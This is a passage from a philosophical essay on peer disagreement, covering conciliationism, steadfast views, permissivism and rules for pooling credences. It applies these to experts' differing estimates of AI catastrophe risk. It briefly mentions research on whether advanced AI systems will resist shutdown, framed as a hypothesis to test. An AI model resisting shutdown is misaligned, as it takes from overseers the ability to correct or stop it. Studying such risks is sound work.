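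Being very confident beforehand isn't enough to justify ignoring a peer either. Christensen imagines a lottery with a million tickets, each printed with three numbers. A ticket wins if its numbers add up to the winning number. I add up the numbers on my friend's ticket and find, as I expected, that she has lost. She adds them up and says she has won. If she isn't joking, I should become far less sure that she has lost. If each of us gets one sum in a hundred wrong, and a wrong sum is equally likely to be any number in the lottery, the chance that she has won is about even.

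This result holds because a mistaken sum would rarely match the winning number. Mistaken arguments for an AI catastrophe are presumably much more common than such a coincidence. An expert who puts the risk at one in a million therefore need not move to 50% after meeting one worried peer, but he can't dismiss her view just by citing his own low estimate.

Richard Feldman's version is about belief rather than credence. According to Lougheed (2019), Feldman argued in 2006 that when a person finds that a peer disagrees with one of her beliefs, she should suspend judgement about it.

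Other conciliatory views are weaker. Christensen says I should move towards my friend's answer to the extent that an error of mine would explain our disagreement as well as an error of my friend's, but he doesn't specify how far. Cosker-Rowland (2017), in *The epistemology of moral disagreement*, says people have to suspend belief only if their peers are substantially divided, roughly between 40/60 and 60/40, and about equally confident. On this view, if nineteen of twenty other diners got the same answer as me, I needn't give it up because one got a different answer.

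In the 2024 AI Impacts survey, 51% of respondents put the risk at 10% or more, so they were almost evenly divided on whether it is that high. Under Cosker-Rowland's rule, an expert who regards these respondents as equally confident peers should suspend belief about whether the risk is at least 10%.

### An expert at 20% meets a peer at 1%

One of Ruth's colleagues, Samir, puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 20%. He meets an engineer who puts it at 1%, and he considers her a peer on this question. Both estimates are for the same event over the same period, and neither has been adjusted for other people's opinions.

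Samir should become less confident that the evidence supports 20%. On the equal weight view, he should think the engineer's reading of the evidence is as likely to be right as his own, and his considered credence should fall. A simple average would put it at 10.5%, though some other ways of combining the numbers give less. The engineer should move too. The same average would roughly halve his estimate but multiply hers by more than ten, so the argument should worry her much more than it reassures him.

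Feldman's version is harder to apply here. Both of them think a catastrophe probably won't happen, so they don't disagree about that in the all-or-nothing sense. They do disagree about whether the risk is above 10%, and on Feldman's view they should both suspend judgement about that. Justin prefers to work with credences because a rule for peers who believe opposite things doesn't cover a dispute in which one of them has already suspended judgement.

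Samir doesn't have to change his first-order view. He can still say that the arguments, as he reads them, point to 20%, as long as he doesn't present that figure as his considered credence.

Samir can also keep his research programme. *No hope for conciliationism* (Dixon, 2024) discusses what the philosopher Will Fleisher calls endorsement, a commitment to pursue and defend a theory during inquiry that doesn't require believing it. Fleisher argues that a field does better when its members pursue different theories, including ones they couldn't yet justify believing. So Samir can go on studying whether AI systems will resist shutdown, even if he now thinks it less likely that they will.

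Whether Samir should change what he campaigns for depends on the policy. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a doctor, Laksha, choosing between surgery and medication for a patient. Her colleagues agree that it is a close call, so she should suspend judgement about which is better. But she can't put off the decision, because continuing to deliberate is in effect choosing not to operate. Samir also has to choose. If a safety rule is worthwhile whenever the risk exceeds 2%, he has as much reason to support it at 10.5% as he had at 20%. But if he supported a moratorium that he thought worthwhile only above 15%, he should now stop.

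He also has good reason to keep arguing with the engineer, because averaging their numbers doesn't show who made the mistake or what it was. If either finds a flaw in the other's argument, they can correct their first-order views instead of just compromising between them.

### Would anyone have convictions left?

A common objection is that conciliationists couldn't hold firm views about anything controversial. Peter van Inwagen, whom Christensen quotes, argues that philosophers who don't want to be sceptics must allow that someone can be justified in accepting a thesis that equally well-qualified philosophers reject. Elga raises the same problem, although he defends the equal weight view. If your peers hold a wide range of positions and you give each equal weight, you will think every one of them, including your own, unlikely to be right. You would then have to give up your convictions about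 politics, philosophy and much of science.

Elga uses the case of Ann and Beth to reply that most people who disagree with you on such matters are, like Beth, people you don't count as peers. You are more likely to count someone as a peer if they share your general outlook, and such people usually agree with you. So you can keep many of your convictions.

A drawback of this reply is that someone whose peers are mostly like-minded will seldom meet dissent that counts. Elga even accepts that if a friend has been wrong often enough about linked questions, her dissent should make you more confident. The reply also gives little protection to the many experts on AI risk who differ on only one or two of the linked questions.

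Christensen is more willing to accept the loss of confidence. He thinks we should often move a long way towards our peers in the cases that worry van Inwagen, and he sees this as good news. We all work from limited evidence and sometimes misjudge it, so other people's opinions give us a chance to correct our mistakes.

People can also become less confident without giving up their beliefs. In an example from Cosker-Rowland, I am extremely confident that we have free will, and my peer Laura only just believes that we don't. If I split the difference with her, I will be less confident but still believe in free will. Samir also keeps a definite opinion, and a 10.5% chance of catastrophe is still high enough to worry about.

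Experts with extreme views give up more conviction when they move towards their peers. If an expert who thinks there is a 99% chance that AI will kill everyone averages with a peer who thinks the chance is 1%, both end up at 50%. The first can no longer say that this outcome is almost certain, nor the second that there is nothing to worry about. But if neither has any independent reason to claim better judgement, it is hard to see what would entitle either of them to keep their original estimate.

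### Does conciliationism undermine itself?

The equal weight view is itself a philosophical position, as Weatherson points out, and philosophers disagree about it. Dixon turns this into an argument against conciliationism. Conciliationists say that people who recognise each other as peers should suspend belief in any claim they disagree about. Philosophers who recognise each other as peers disagree about conciliationism, so by its own standard they should suspend belief in it.

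Elga responded to a version of this problem in 2010 by arguing that conciliationism should not apply to itself. As Dixon explains it, Elga argued that any fundamental method must be dogmatic about its own correctness, because a method that recommended abandoning itself would give inconsistent instructions. Elga took this to be a constraint on rules and methods in general, so he didn't think he was making a special exception for his own view.

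According to Dixon, Christensen, who is also a conciliationist, objected that the exemption begs the question and undercuts the reasons for being conciliatory. If I should take seriously the possibility that I got a restaurant bill wrong, why not the possibility that I got the epistemology of disagreement wrong? Dixon describes a different defence from Bogardus, in *A Vindication of the Equal-Weight View*, which is that we can simply see that the equal weight view is true, in which case disagreement doesn't defeat it. But many philosophers who have considered the view don't see that it is true.

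Dixon thinks every such defence will fail because it will rest on some premise that peers dispute, and conciliationists will have to suspend belief in that premise too. Some conciliationists reply that the problem may be temporary, because philosophers might come to agree. Dixon doubts this, since philosophers rarely reach consensus on substantive questions. He concludes that we should give up on conciliationism and believe it is probably false.

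The last step of Dixon's argument is doubtful. He grants that the self-undermining argument doesn't by itself show that conciliationism is false, so he adds the principle that we should disbelieve a theory if we aren't justified in believing it and almost certainly never will be. But by conciliatory standards, peer disagreement also prevents us from being justified in believing the rival, steadfast view. If the disagreement will never end, Dixon's principle seems to require us to disbelieve both views, even though one is roughly the denial of the other. A permanent and fairly even dispute is a better reason for having a middling credence in each than for disbelieving both.

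Justin's defence starts by using credences to show that conciliationists can keep some beliefs that their peers dispute. If one philosopher has a credence of 90% in conciliationism and a peer has 50%, they can meet at 70%, which may be high enough for belief. Dixon had considered this example in a footnote and called such cases unlikely outliers. Justin answers that the average could also stay high in a larger group if most members favoured the view and only a few strongly rejected it.

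Justin claims only to show that a version of conciliationism could survive its own test. He is right that this could happen, but he doesn't show that any version passes the test today, and the current split among philosophers doesn't favour it. Dixon names ten philosophers who defend steadfast views and seven who defend conciliatory ones, though he doesn't claim that either list is complete. If the ten had a credence of 10% in conciliationism and the seven had 90%, the average would be about 43%.

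So Dixon hasn't shown that conciliationism is hopeless, but conciliationists have reason to be only moderately confident in it. Christensen seems to accept this. He told 3:16 AM, a site that interviews philosophers, that he is much less confident in conciliationism than he would be if all the excellent epistemologists endorsed it, though probably still a bit more confident than the view permits. Justin thinks the larger unsettled question is whether evidence about our own reliability should change our beliefs about the world at all. If it should, he expects some form of conciliationism to follow.

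Philosophers haven't settled the debate over conciliationism, but if Samir thinks it has a fair chance of being true, he has some reason to move towards the engineer's 1%. Staying at exactly 20% would be hard to justify unless he were nearly certain that conciliationism is false.

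## The case for standing firm

Philosophers who defend steadfast views think Samir is sometimes entitled to keep his estimate of the risk at 20% after hearing that an able engineer puts it at 1%. They give several different reasons, but each applies to fewer experts on AI risk than it first seems to.

### If you judged the evidence correctly

Suppose the evidence about AI supports 20%, so Samir has read it correctly and the engineer hasn't. On the right reasons view, which Kelly defended in *The Epistemic Significance of Disagreement*, Samir may keep his credence, and the engineer should move to 20%, as she should have done before they met.

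Samir can take this view and still regard the engineer as his peer. Kelly points out that one of two equally skilled chess players sometimes beats the other decisively. Samir likewise only has to think that he weighed the evidence better this time, not that he is the better judge in general or that the engineer is more likely to make the next mistake.

In Kelly's argument for the view, the two of them start with the same evidence about AI. When they meet, they also learn that one competent person took it to support 20% and another took it to support 1%. If these two facts count equally, they cancel out, and the original evidence still supports whatever it supported before.

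Kelly also suggests that a colleague's opinion may add nothing for someone who already has the evidence behind it. An insurer charges teenagers more because, as a group, they drive recklessly. If it knew exactly how recklessly a particular teenager drove, it would no longer need his age. Similarly, someone who weighs a colleague's evidence and then counts her opinion too may be counting the evidence twice. Kelly doesn't think this argument is decisive, and the comparison is weak because the insurer in the example knows how the teenager drives, while Samir can only judge how strongly the evidence points to a catastrophe, and the engineer disputes that judgement.

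Kelly also argues that chance can determine who holds a view. If a tyrant killed everyone on one side of a debate, the arguments for the other side would be no better. Kelly also imagines a world where philosophers know all the arguments we know about some puzzle but all happen to favour the same side. He doubts that a student who had studied those arguments thoroughly should reach a different conclusion in that world than in ours. Similarly, if every sceptic left AI research, the case for expecting a catastrophe would be no stronger. This is a good reason not to treat the number of people who hold a view as an argument for it. But it doesn't show that the student can ignore other people's opinions, because she may have misjudged the arguments in either world.

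Michael Titelbaum reaches a similar view from what he calls the Fixed Point Thesis. As the Stanford Encyclopedia explains it, the thesis is that a false belief about which attitude is rational is always a failure of rationality. So if 20% is the rational response to the evidence, it remains the rational response no matter how many able people tell Samir otherwise.

The main difficulty is that neither Samir nor the engineer can tell from their own perspective which of them is right. Her reasons convince her as fully as his convince him, and she can use the same argument to stay at 1%. Kelly accepts this. He says that the reasonable one is typically whoever evaluated the evidence correctly, and that it is often hard to work out who that is. An all-knowing observer could therefore use his view to grade the two of them, but it doesn't help either of them decide what to do. His view also conflicts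 with what most people think about the restaurant bill, which is that even the diner who did the sum correctly ought to lose some confidence.

The argument that the two opinions cancel out also has a gap. Before they met, Samir already knew that one competent judge, himself, thought the evidence supported 20%. If that counted in favour of 20%, the engineer's opinion now cancels it, and Samir has less support for 20% than before. The Stanford Encyclopedia credits this reply to Jonathan Matheson and reports that Kelly has since given up the argument.

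Even if the right reasons view is correct, it can't justify everyone in standing firm. Ruth's estimate is 2%, Samir's is 20% and the engineer's is 1%, so if the evidence supports a single number, at most one of them may keep their estimate. An expert who relies on this view has to show that they have read the evidence correctly, which they would have had to do anyway.

### When the evidence outweighs the dissent

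In *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, Kelly replaces the right reasons view with what he calls the total evidence view. On this view, what you should believe after a disagreement depends on both the original evidence and the conclusions you and your peer drew from it.

Kelly imagines that you and I have the same evidence, which makes some hypothesis quite unlikely. You give it 20%, which is reasonable, and I give it 80% because I have badly overestimated the evidence. On the equal weight view, we should both move to 50%. Kelly agrees that I should come down and accepts that you should probably go up a little. But he finds it implausible that we should move equally far when only I made a mistake. If we did, the original evidence would no longer affect what we should believe.

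In another of his cases, the evidence supports a 30% probability for a hypothesis, but one person gives it 70% and another gives it 90%. They compare notes, find that they have exactly the same weak evidence, and settle on 80%. It would be odd if this conversation made 80% reasonable. The case matters for AI risk because experts often talk mainly to people who agree with them. If two members of a safety team start at 70% and 90%, learning how close they are doesn't give them good grounds for 80%. The same is true of two sceptics who start at 0.1% and 1% and settle on a figure in between.

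The Stanford Encyclopedia describes two conciliationist replies. Matheson compares the two disagreeing peers to a logician who has made a subtle error in a proof. If a capable colleague checks the proof and also misses the error, the logician may reasonably be quite confident in it, because misleading evidence is still evidence. Christensen replies that the peers responded properly to each other's opinions but carried over their earlier mistakes. His reply seems right, but it means that an expert who splits the difference has only responded well to a colleague, and still can't claim that the resulting number is well founded.

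Kelly also asks why opinions should be a special kind of evidence. Suppose a machine is right about 70% of the time when it indicates rain, and a human forecaster is about equally reliable. You would weigh the machine's signal along with everything else you knew about the weather. Kelly sees no reason why the forecaster's opinion should override the other evidence when the machine's signal doesn't.

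On this view, how much dissent matters depends on how strong it is compared with the evidence. Kelly describes a mathematician who, working alone, finds a sound proof of a famous conjecture and becomes practically certain that the conjecture is true. She shows the proof to several colleagues, one at a time so that they can't influence each other. Each tells her that it is unsound, and eventually the whole mathematical community agrees with them. Kelly thinks she should no longer be practically certain of the conjecture, even though her proof is sound.

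In another of Kelly's cases, someone who knows a great deal about the Holocaust meets a person who denies that it happened. Because of her evidence, she should stay as confident as she was. Kelly uses the case to argue against the independence principle. He doubts that she would have much reason to discount the denier if she had to set aside her evidence that the Holocaust happened. But the denier in the example is grossly ignorant of the evidence, and she could find that out by asking what he has read. So she may have an independent reason to discount him.

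The evidence about AI risk is far less conclusive than the documents and testimony about the Holocaust, and nobody has anything like a proof. So on the total evidence view, informed dissent should count for a good deal. If the evidence really supports 20%, Samir may end up closer to 20% than to the engineer's 1%, perhaps at 14% or 15% rather than the simple average of 10.5%, but he can't stay at exactly 20%. The view gives him no formula for how far to move. That depends on how strongly the evidence supports his number, which is what he and the engineer disagree about.

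### More than one reasonable answer

Permissivists think the same evidence can allow more than one rational credence, so Samir and the engineer could both have read it correctly, contrary to what we have assumed so far. Kelly gives a modest example in which I am 70% confident of something, you are slightly less confident, and each of us recognises that the other's credence is perfectly reasonable too. He sees no reason why either of us should have to change credence.

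The opposing claim, the uniqueness thesis, is that any body of evidence supports exactly one rational level of confidence in any proposition. Kelly thinks it is false, although he assumes it for the sake of argument in most of his case against the equal weight view. Roger White argued for it in 2005. He asked why, if the evidence permitted someone either to believe a claim or to disbelieve it, weighing that evidence would be a better way to reach the truth than taking a pill that produced one of the two beliefs at random. Miriam Schoenfield, defending permissivism in 2014, replied that people weigh evidence by their own standards, so someone who thinks their standards tend to lead to the truth has a reason to prefer the conclusion those standards support to one produced by a pill.

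AI risk is a plausible case for permissivism because the evidence is sparse. We have no record of earlier civilisations building machines more capable than themselves, so we cannot calculate how often they survived. An expert's estimate therefore depends heavily on their prior, the credence they start with before considering the evidence. Suppose one expert starts at 1% and another at 10%, and both then learn something that is four times as likely if AI will lead to catastrophe as if it won't. If both update correctly, the first ends up at about 4% and the second at about 31%. If the new evidence were 10,000 times as likely instead of four, both would end up above 99%, and their different priors would hardly matter.

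Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that people who update in this way can't go on disagreeing if they start with the same priors and have common knowledge of each other's opinions. Kelly points out that assuming the same priors amounts to assuming that people already agree about what any piece of evidence would show. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out lasting disagreement between the two experts in the example.

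Other sciences have had disputes that the data couldn't settle at the time. Cocchiaro and Trpin (2025), in *The puzzle of scientific disagreement*, describe one about magnetic monopoles, hypothetical particles with only one magnetic pole. In 1975, a group led by P. B. Price claimed to have found a monopole, and Luis Alvarez and other physicists at Berkeley rejected the claim. Sociologists who later studied the controversy argued that the data fitted both interpretations equally well.

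But Cocchiaro and Trpin think peers face pressure to conciliate even if permissivism is true. Sensible permissivists hold that the evidence allows only a limited range of credences, so a peer's disagreement may be a sign that your credence is outside that range. And even if you and your peer are both rational, you can't both be equally close to the truth. Following Christensen, they argue that people who care about being accurate should revise their credences when they learn that someone equally reliable has reached a different answer. The expert at 4% may have reasoned well from her prior and still wonder whether that prior was a good one.

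It is also unclear how wide the range of reasonable estimates is. Kelly's example involves a slight difference, whereas Samir's estimate is twenty times the engineer's. Permissivists who want to defend both numbers have to say why the range is that wide, and whether it also includes the 99% that some experts give. If it does, it is hard to say what an unreasonable estimate would be.

Evidence can permit a view without making it representative in either sense. We can't infer from the permission how many colleagues agree. And if the evidence permits any estimate from 4% to 31%, the expert at 31% can say only that a competent judge might reach her number, not that one would. The more she relies on permissivism to keep her estimate, the less justified she is in expecting other people to share it.

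### When the dissenter must be joking

Lackey (2008), in *A Justificationist View of Disagreement’s Epistemic Significance*, calls people "nonconformists" if they think you can rationally keep a belief that a peer rejects. She thinks this depends on how well justified your belief was to begin with.

Lackey imagines having coffee with a colleague, Harry, and counting the members of their department who are going to a conference. Two are going on Wednesday and two on Thursday, so she says that four are going. Harry replies that two and two don't make four. Lackey thinks she needn't become any less confident. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, her reasoning is that she was extremely well justified in her sum, and a disagreement this strange means that something has gone badly wrong with one of them. She knows that she is sincere and paying attention, but she can't be nearly as sure about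 Harry, so the best explanation is that something is wrong with him. She agrees that the diners in the restaurant case should become less confident, because neither was so well justified in their sum.

Both parts of this explanation matter. Christensen's lottery example shows that strong justification isn't enough, because even if you are very well justified in believing that a friend's ticket lost, you should still take her seriously when she says it won. Knowledge of your own state of mind helps only if the disagreement is so odd that the other person is probably joking, confused or ill. Matheson adds that defenders of the equal weight view can accept this use of personal information, because it doesn't depend on the disputed reasoning. Lackey's example may therefore support a conclusion that conciliationists already accept.

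Probably no one is this well justified in an estimate of AI risk. An expert might be very confident that AI won't kill everyone, but she couldn't reasonably treat a colleague's 20% estimate as she would treat a denial that two and two make four. She knows from the surveys to expect such estimates, and when many able people give them, she can't explain them as lapses of attention.

Peter van Inwagen's disagreement with David Lewis is a good test of the case for standing firm. Van Inwagen believes that nobody could have free will if determinism were true, that is, if the past and the laws of nature fixed everything that happens. Lewis, one of the leading philosophers of his generation, thought that free will and determinism were compatible. He understood every argument van Inwagen could offer and remained unconvinced. Van Inwagen asked how he could keep his own belief when Lewis disagreed.

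Lackey's view doesn't seem to let van Inwagen stand firm against Lewis. Van Inwagen's knowledge of his own sincerity and attention couldn't help him, because nobody could seriously suggest that Lewis was joking or distracted. Incompatibilism also wasn't as obvious as a simple sum. In 1996, van Inwagen considered a different answer, that he might have some insight that Lewis lacked and that he couldn't put into words.

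Such insights may exist, but Richard Feldman replies that both sides can claim them. If van Inwagen had a private insight into free will, Lewis might have had one too. In Feldman's example, you and I look out of a window at a university quad. I seem to see the dean standing there, and you seem to see nobody. We both have good eyesight and are honest. Each of us can describe what we see but can't share the experience itself. Feldman thinks we should both become much less confident.

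Experts on AI risk also appeal to insights they can't fully explain. The engineer may have a feel for how AI systems fail, and Samir for how safeguards fail, so each can reasonably say that the other is missing something. To favour his own insight over hers, Samir would need some sign that it is more reliable, such as a record of correctly predicting which safeguards would fail. But that record would mainly show that he is a good judge of safeguards, and the engineer might have an equally good record of predicting what AI systems can do.

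Other philosophers say that people have to place a basic trust in their own faculties. This is a separate argument about how to compare oneself with others.

### What a field gains from people who persist

A scientist who keeps her view when her peers disagree may help her field even if she is wrong. Kelly cites a tradition of thinkers, including John Stuart Mill and Friedrich Hayek, who held that a variety of opinions now produces better evidence later. He adds that people tend to underrate the case for a view until they meet someone who actually holds it.

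Cocchiaro and Trpin collect historical and theoretical support for standing firm. Joseph Priestley went on defending the phlogiston theory of combustion against strong evidence, and many naturalists resisted Darwin's theory until they died. Cocchiaro and Trpin suggest that such stubbornness has often contributed to long-run progress. Kevin Zollman's computer models show one way this could happen. When some scientists resist strong evidence against their favourite theory, disagreement lasts longer and the community is less likely to settle on a false theory too soon. Michael Strevens argues that scientists who want credit, and not just the truth, spread themselves over more research programmes, which improves the community's chances of finding the truth.

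Cocchiaro and Trpin conclude that scientists are under pressure both to conciliate and to stand firm. If two friends disagree about whether a distant car was a Jeep or a Land Rover and can't look again, they should usually conciliate. But two research teams that disagree about the cause of a rare disease may do better to follow their own ideas until they have more evidence.

AI risk is more like the rare disease in this respect, because researchers can still learn a great deal. But governments have to make decisions before the research is finished. In Cocchiaro and Trpin's main example, the epidemiologists Johan Giesecke and Neil Ferguson disagreed early in the COVID-19 pandemic about how deadly the disease was and how much severe restrictions would change the number of deaths in the long run. Giesecke advised Sweden's public health agency, and Ferguson was one of the scientists advising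 the British government. Their persistence may have helped epidemiology, but a scientist who held on to an estimate for the good of the field would have poorly served a minister who needed to know the likely death toll.

The solution is to distinguish accepting a hypothesis from believing it. Accepting a hypothesis here means using it as a working assumption, for example by designing experiments around it, without necessarily having high credence in it. Fleisher's notion of endorsement is a form of acceptance, and it lets Samir keep his research programme.

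Suppose Samir works on the assumption that advanced AI systems will resist shutdown, and builds tests to catch them doing so. An engineer assumes that they will remain tools, and looks for failures caused by careless use. The field learns more than it would if both worked from a compromise between the two assumptions. Neither of them has to believe that their own assumption is probably true. Samir might give his only a 15% chance and still think it worth spending his career on, because so much would be at stake if it were true.

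The argument from inquiry gives Samir a reason to keep working on the hypothesis, but the benefit to the field is no evidence that the hypothesis is true. Strevens's work suggests that the desire for credit can spread researchers across different programmes, so a field may get this benefit without overconfident members. Some people probably work harder on ideas they firmly believe. But if an expert has kept a high credence partly because it motivates him, other people shouldn't treat it as his reading of the evidence.

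### What scientists say about reasonable disagreement

Beebe, Baghramian and colleagues (2018), in *Divergent Perspectives on Expert Disagreement*, asked scientists about several of these issues. In early 2017 they surveyed 3,367 people, including 457 climate scientists, 200 climate policy experts and 99 astrophysicists who study cosmic rays. The rest were students and university alumni. The experts answered questions about disagreement in their own field on a scale from 1 (completely disagree) to 7 (completely agree), and their average answers included these:

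| Statement | Climate scientists | Climate policy experts | Astrophysicists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two equally well-informed experts might reasonably draw different conclusions from the same data | 3.6 | 4.1 | 4.8 |
| Learning that equally well-informed experts disagree with me sometimes makes me less confident | 3.6 | 3.2 | 4.5 |
| When an expert rejects the field's dominant views, I usually wonder how well informed they are | 5.0 | 5.0 | 4.1 |
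| Disagreement can be good for my field | 4.5 | 4.5 | 5.5 |

The climate scientists were less permissive than the astrophysicists, less willing to lose confidence, and more inclined to doubt that a dissenter was well informed. Beebe and colleagues think politics may explain some of this, since climate scientists often meet pundits who pose as experts. The astrophysicists work with scarce data and know that much about cosmic rays is uncertain. Only about half of the astrophysicists can have answered these questions, because each participant received one of two questionnaires. The statement about confidence also concerns what people do rather than what they ought to do.

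AI risk is like cosmic-ray physics in that the data settle few questions, and like climate science in that the subject has become political. The survey included no AI researchers, so we can't tell from it which group they resemble more.

Philosophers often use permissivism to defend standing firm, but Beebe and colleagues found that people who thought equally well-informed experts could reasonably reach different conclusions were somewhat more likely to say that such disagreement made them less confident (a correlation of 0.18). They were also less likely to doubt that dissenters were well informed (−0.20). Both correlations are small, but they make sense together. If I think a colleague's conclusion is reasonable, I can't easily dismiss it as ignorance, and I have to consider that it may be closer to the truth than mine.

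## How far to move, and how to count many dissenters

Suppose Samir accepts that the engineer's opinion counts for as much as his own. He still doesn't know what number to adopt. He is at 20% and she is at 1%, and rules that treat them equally give answers from 0.25% to 10.5%.

Easwaran, Fenton-Glynn and colleagues (2016), in *Updating on the Credences of Others*, argue that the equal weight view requires only symmetry, meaning that the result should be the same if the two people swapped credences. Many philosophers take the view to mean a simple average, which is symmetric, but other rules are too.

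In principle, Samir should treat the engineer's credence as evidence. He would ask how likely she was to say 1% if a catastrophe is coming and how likely if one isn't, and update accordingly. Easwaran and colleagues regard this as the correct method, but people seldom know these probabilities for a colleague, let alone one they have just met, so they look for shortcuts.

### Combining 20% and 1%

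The simple average of 20% and 1% is 10.5%. The alternatives use odds, which are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. Samir's 20% is odds of 1 to 4, and the engineer's 1% is odds of 1 to 99.

One alternative is the geometric mean of the odds, which is the square root of the product of the two odds. The product is 1 to 396, and its square root is about 1 to 19.9, or a probability of 4.8%.

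Easwaran and colleagues propose leaving out the square root. If two people have credences p and q, their multiplicative rule gives both a new credence of

pq / (pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)).

For Samir and the engineer, this leaves odds of 1 to 396, or a probability of about 0.25%. The answer is lower than either of their credences because the rule treats the two opinions as independent pieces of evidence and measures each against an even prior of 50%. By that standard, even Samir's 20% is evidence against a catastrophe, by a factor of 4. The engineer's 1% is evidence against it by a factor of 99, and multiplying the two factors gives 396.

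The natural starting point is not always 50%. Easwaran and colleagues give the example of friends planning a beach trip in Southern California, where 80% of days are sunny. If one friend says there is an 80% chance of sun on Saturday, the others learn nothing new. Easwaran and colleagues therefore divide out the prior that everyone shares. Suppose Samir and the engineer both started at 5%, or odds of 1 to 19. Dividing the product of their odds by these prior odds gives about 1 to 20.8, or 4.6%. Samir's evidence raises the odds by a factor of nearly 5 and the engineer's lowers them by a factor of just over 5, so the combined estimate stays close to 5%.

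The rules also differ when people agree, as the right-hand column shows:

| Rule | Credences of 20% and 1% | Credences of 20% and 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Simple average | 10.5% | 20% |
| Geometric mean of the odds | 4.8% | 20% |
| Multiplicative rule, even prior | 0.25% | 5.9% |
| Multiplicative rule, shared prior of 5% | 4.6% | 54% |

The 54% can make sense when people have separate evidence. If two people start at 5% and each finds evidence that justifies raising this to 20%, someone who has both pieces of evidence should go above 20%. Easwaran and colleagues call this synergy. They borrow an example from Christensen in which a doctor is 97% confident that a dose is right, and an equally good colleague, working independently, is 96% confident in the same dose. The first doctor should become more confident, but either kind of average would make him slightly less so. The multiplicative rule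 raises his confidence to about 99.9%.

### What each rule takes for granted

Averaging the credences makes sense if one of the two people has read the evidence correctly and nobody can tell which. Repeated averaging has a known defect, which is that the result depends on the order in which people meet. If Samir averages with the engineer first and then with Ruth, who is at 2%, he ends up at 6.25%. If he meets Ruth first, he ends up at 6%. If he meets them together and averages all three numbers, he gets 7.7%. He can avoid this by keeping a tally of everyone whose opinion he has already used, but few people could do that for all their beliefs.

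The geometric mean is the multiplicative rule with each opinion given half weight, so it treats two people as having only one person's worth of evidence between them. It is also very sensitive to tiny probabilities. If the engineer had said 0.01% instead of 1%, the simple average would hardly have changed (10.0%), but the geometric mean would have fallen from 4.8% to 0.5%. Few people can tell whether their credence in something so unusual is closer to 1% or 0.01%.

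The multiplicative rule assumes that the two people have separate evidence. *Updating on the evidence of others* (2024) cites a result of Dietrich's that, for opinions about an objective chance, the rule in effect adds the other person's evidence to your own. If you both have the same evidence, you will count it twice. The rule can also give impossible answers. In an example from Easwaran and colleagues, two people know that a coin is either fair or biased 2 to 1 towards heads, and each puts the chance of heads at 60%. Applied directly to heads, the rule gives 69%, although both know that the chance can't be above 67%.

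Dividing out a shared prior suits cases where people agree on a starting credence, collect evidence separately, and then compare results. Samir and the engineer never agreed on a starting credence, and the answer depends heavily on which one we assume. If they both started at 1%, the engineer's evidence hasn't moved her, so Samir should stay at 20% and she should join him. If they both started at 0.1%, both should go up to about 72%.

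### When both have the same evidence

Samir and the engineer have read mostly the same papers, so her 1% is mainly evidence about what those papers support. In such cases, Easwaran and colleagues suggest applying the multiplicative rule to hypotheses about what the evidence supports, rather than directly to the event.

Suppose Samir and the engineer agree that the evidence supports either 20.5% or 0.5%. Samir is 97.5% sure of the higher figure, which gives him an overall credence of 20%. She is 97.5% sure of the lower one, which gives her 1%. When they meet, their equal and opposite opinions cancel out, so each should think the two figures equally likely. Both end up at 10.5%, the simple average of their original credences.

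But this result holds only if they are equally sure of their readings. If the candidates are instead 40% and 0.6%, Samir's 20% means he is almost evenly split between them, while the engineer's 1% means she is about 99% sure of the lower figure. The same rule then moves both to about 1%.

So when experts share their evidence and are about equally sure of how to read it, the simple average is better justified than its critics might suggest. Before averaging, Samir should ask the engineer how firm her 1% is and tell her how firm his 20% is. AI Impacts' surveys collect single probabilities, which don't show how firm each estimate is.

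### A hundred engineers

Suppose a hundred engineers each put the risk at 1%. If Samir averages all 101 opinions, he gets 1.2%. The multiplicative rule with a prior of 5% gives a probability with more than seventy zeros after the decimal point. No collection of opinions about AI could justify a number that small. The rule fails here because the engineers' opinions aren't a hundred separate pieces of evidence.

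The dissenters may have had the same teachers and read the same textbooks. Some may have adopted a respected colleague's opinion without examining the question, and several may have relied on the same colleague. If the common source is wrong, they will all tend to be wrong in the same direction.

Statisticians have a standard way to measure how much such overlap matters. Suppose n people make estimates that are equally accurate, and the errors of any two of them have a correlation of ρ, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if everyone makes the same one. If each estimate has an error variance of σ², their average has a variance of σ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n. The average of m independent estimates has a variance of σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of independent opinions:

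m = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

For a hundred engineers and a correlation of 0.3, this is 100/30.7, or about 3.3. If Samir counts the engineers as 3.3 people and himself as one, the weighted average is about 5.5% instead of 1.2%.

Adding more engineers would make almost no difference, because the effective number of independent opinions cannot exceed 1/ρ, where ρ is the correlation between their errors. The 1,489 respondents who answered AI Impacts' questions about extinction in 2024 would also be worth about 3.3 independent opinions if ρ were 0.3, about 10 if it were 0.1, and about 94 if it were 0.01.

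Nobody knows the value of ρ for AI risk, since measuring people's errors requires knowing the right answer. The wide spread of survey answers doesn't show that ρ is low, because an error that everyone shares shifts every answer by the same amount and leaves the spread unchanged.

The formula also assumes that every pair of people has equally correlated errors, but experts belong to schools of thought. Suppose 99 engineers trained together and their errors have a correlation of 0.3. A hundredth engineer from the same school would add less than a thousandth of an independent opinion. An equally accurate outsider whose errors are unrelated to theirs would add one full independent opinion, provided Samir gave it suitably more weight than each engineer's. He would learn more from that outsider than from another 99 engineers from the school.

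Easwaran and colleagues suggest a similar adjustment to their rule. If you think five peers are worth only three independent ones, you can give each a weight of 3/5. But they regard it as an open question whether any simple formula handles correlated opinions well.

### Whether a borrowed opinion adds anything

Kelly accepts that when enough reliable people reach their opinions independently, those opinions can outweigh the original evidence. In that case, his total evidence view recommends practically the same thing as the equal weight view. But he warns that "numbers mean little in the absence of independence". He discusses the old argument that God exists because nearly everyone believes in a god. Agreement among billions of people who learned a belief from each other may be weaker evidence for it than agreement among a handful who each arrived at it alone.

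Kelly also uses an observation by the philosopher G. A. Cohen about the distinction between analytic truths (true by virtue of meaning) and synthetic ones. Philosophers of Cohen's generation who trained at Oxford almost all accepted the distinction, while most of those who trained at Harvard rejected it, as did the leading philosopher there. Cohen couldn't believe that this was an accident. Kelly's point is that when students follow their teacher, their opinions add no further evidence to hers, even though students with a good teacher may well be right more often by agreeing with her.

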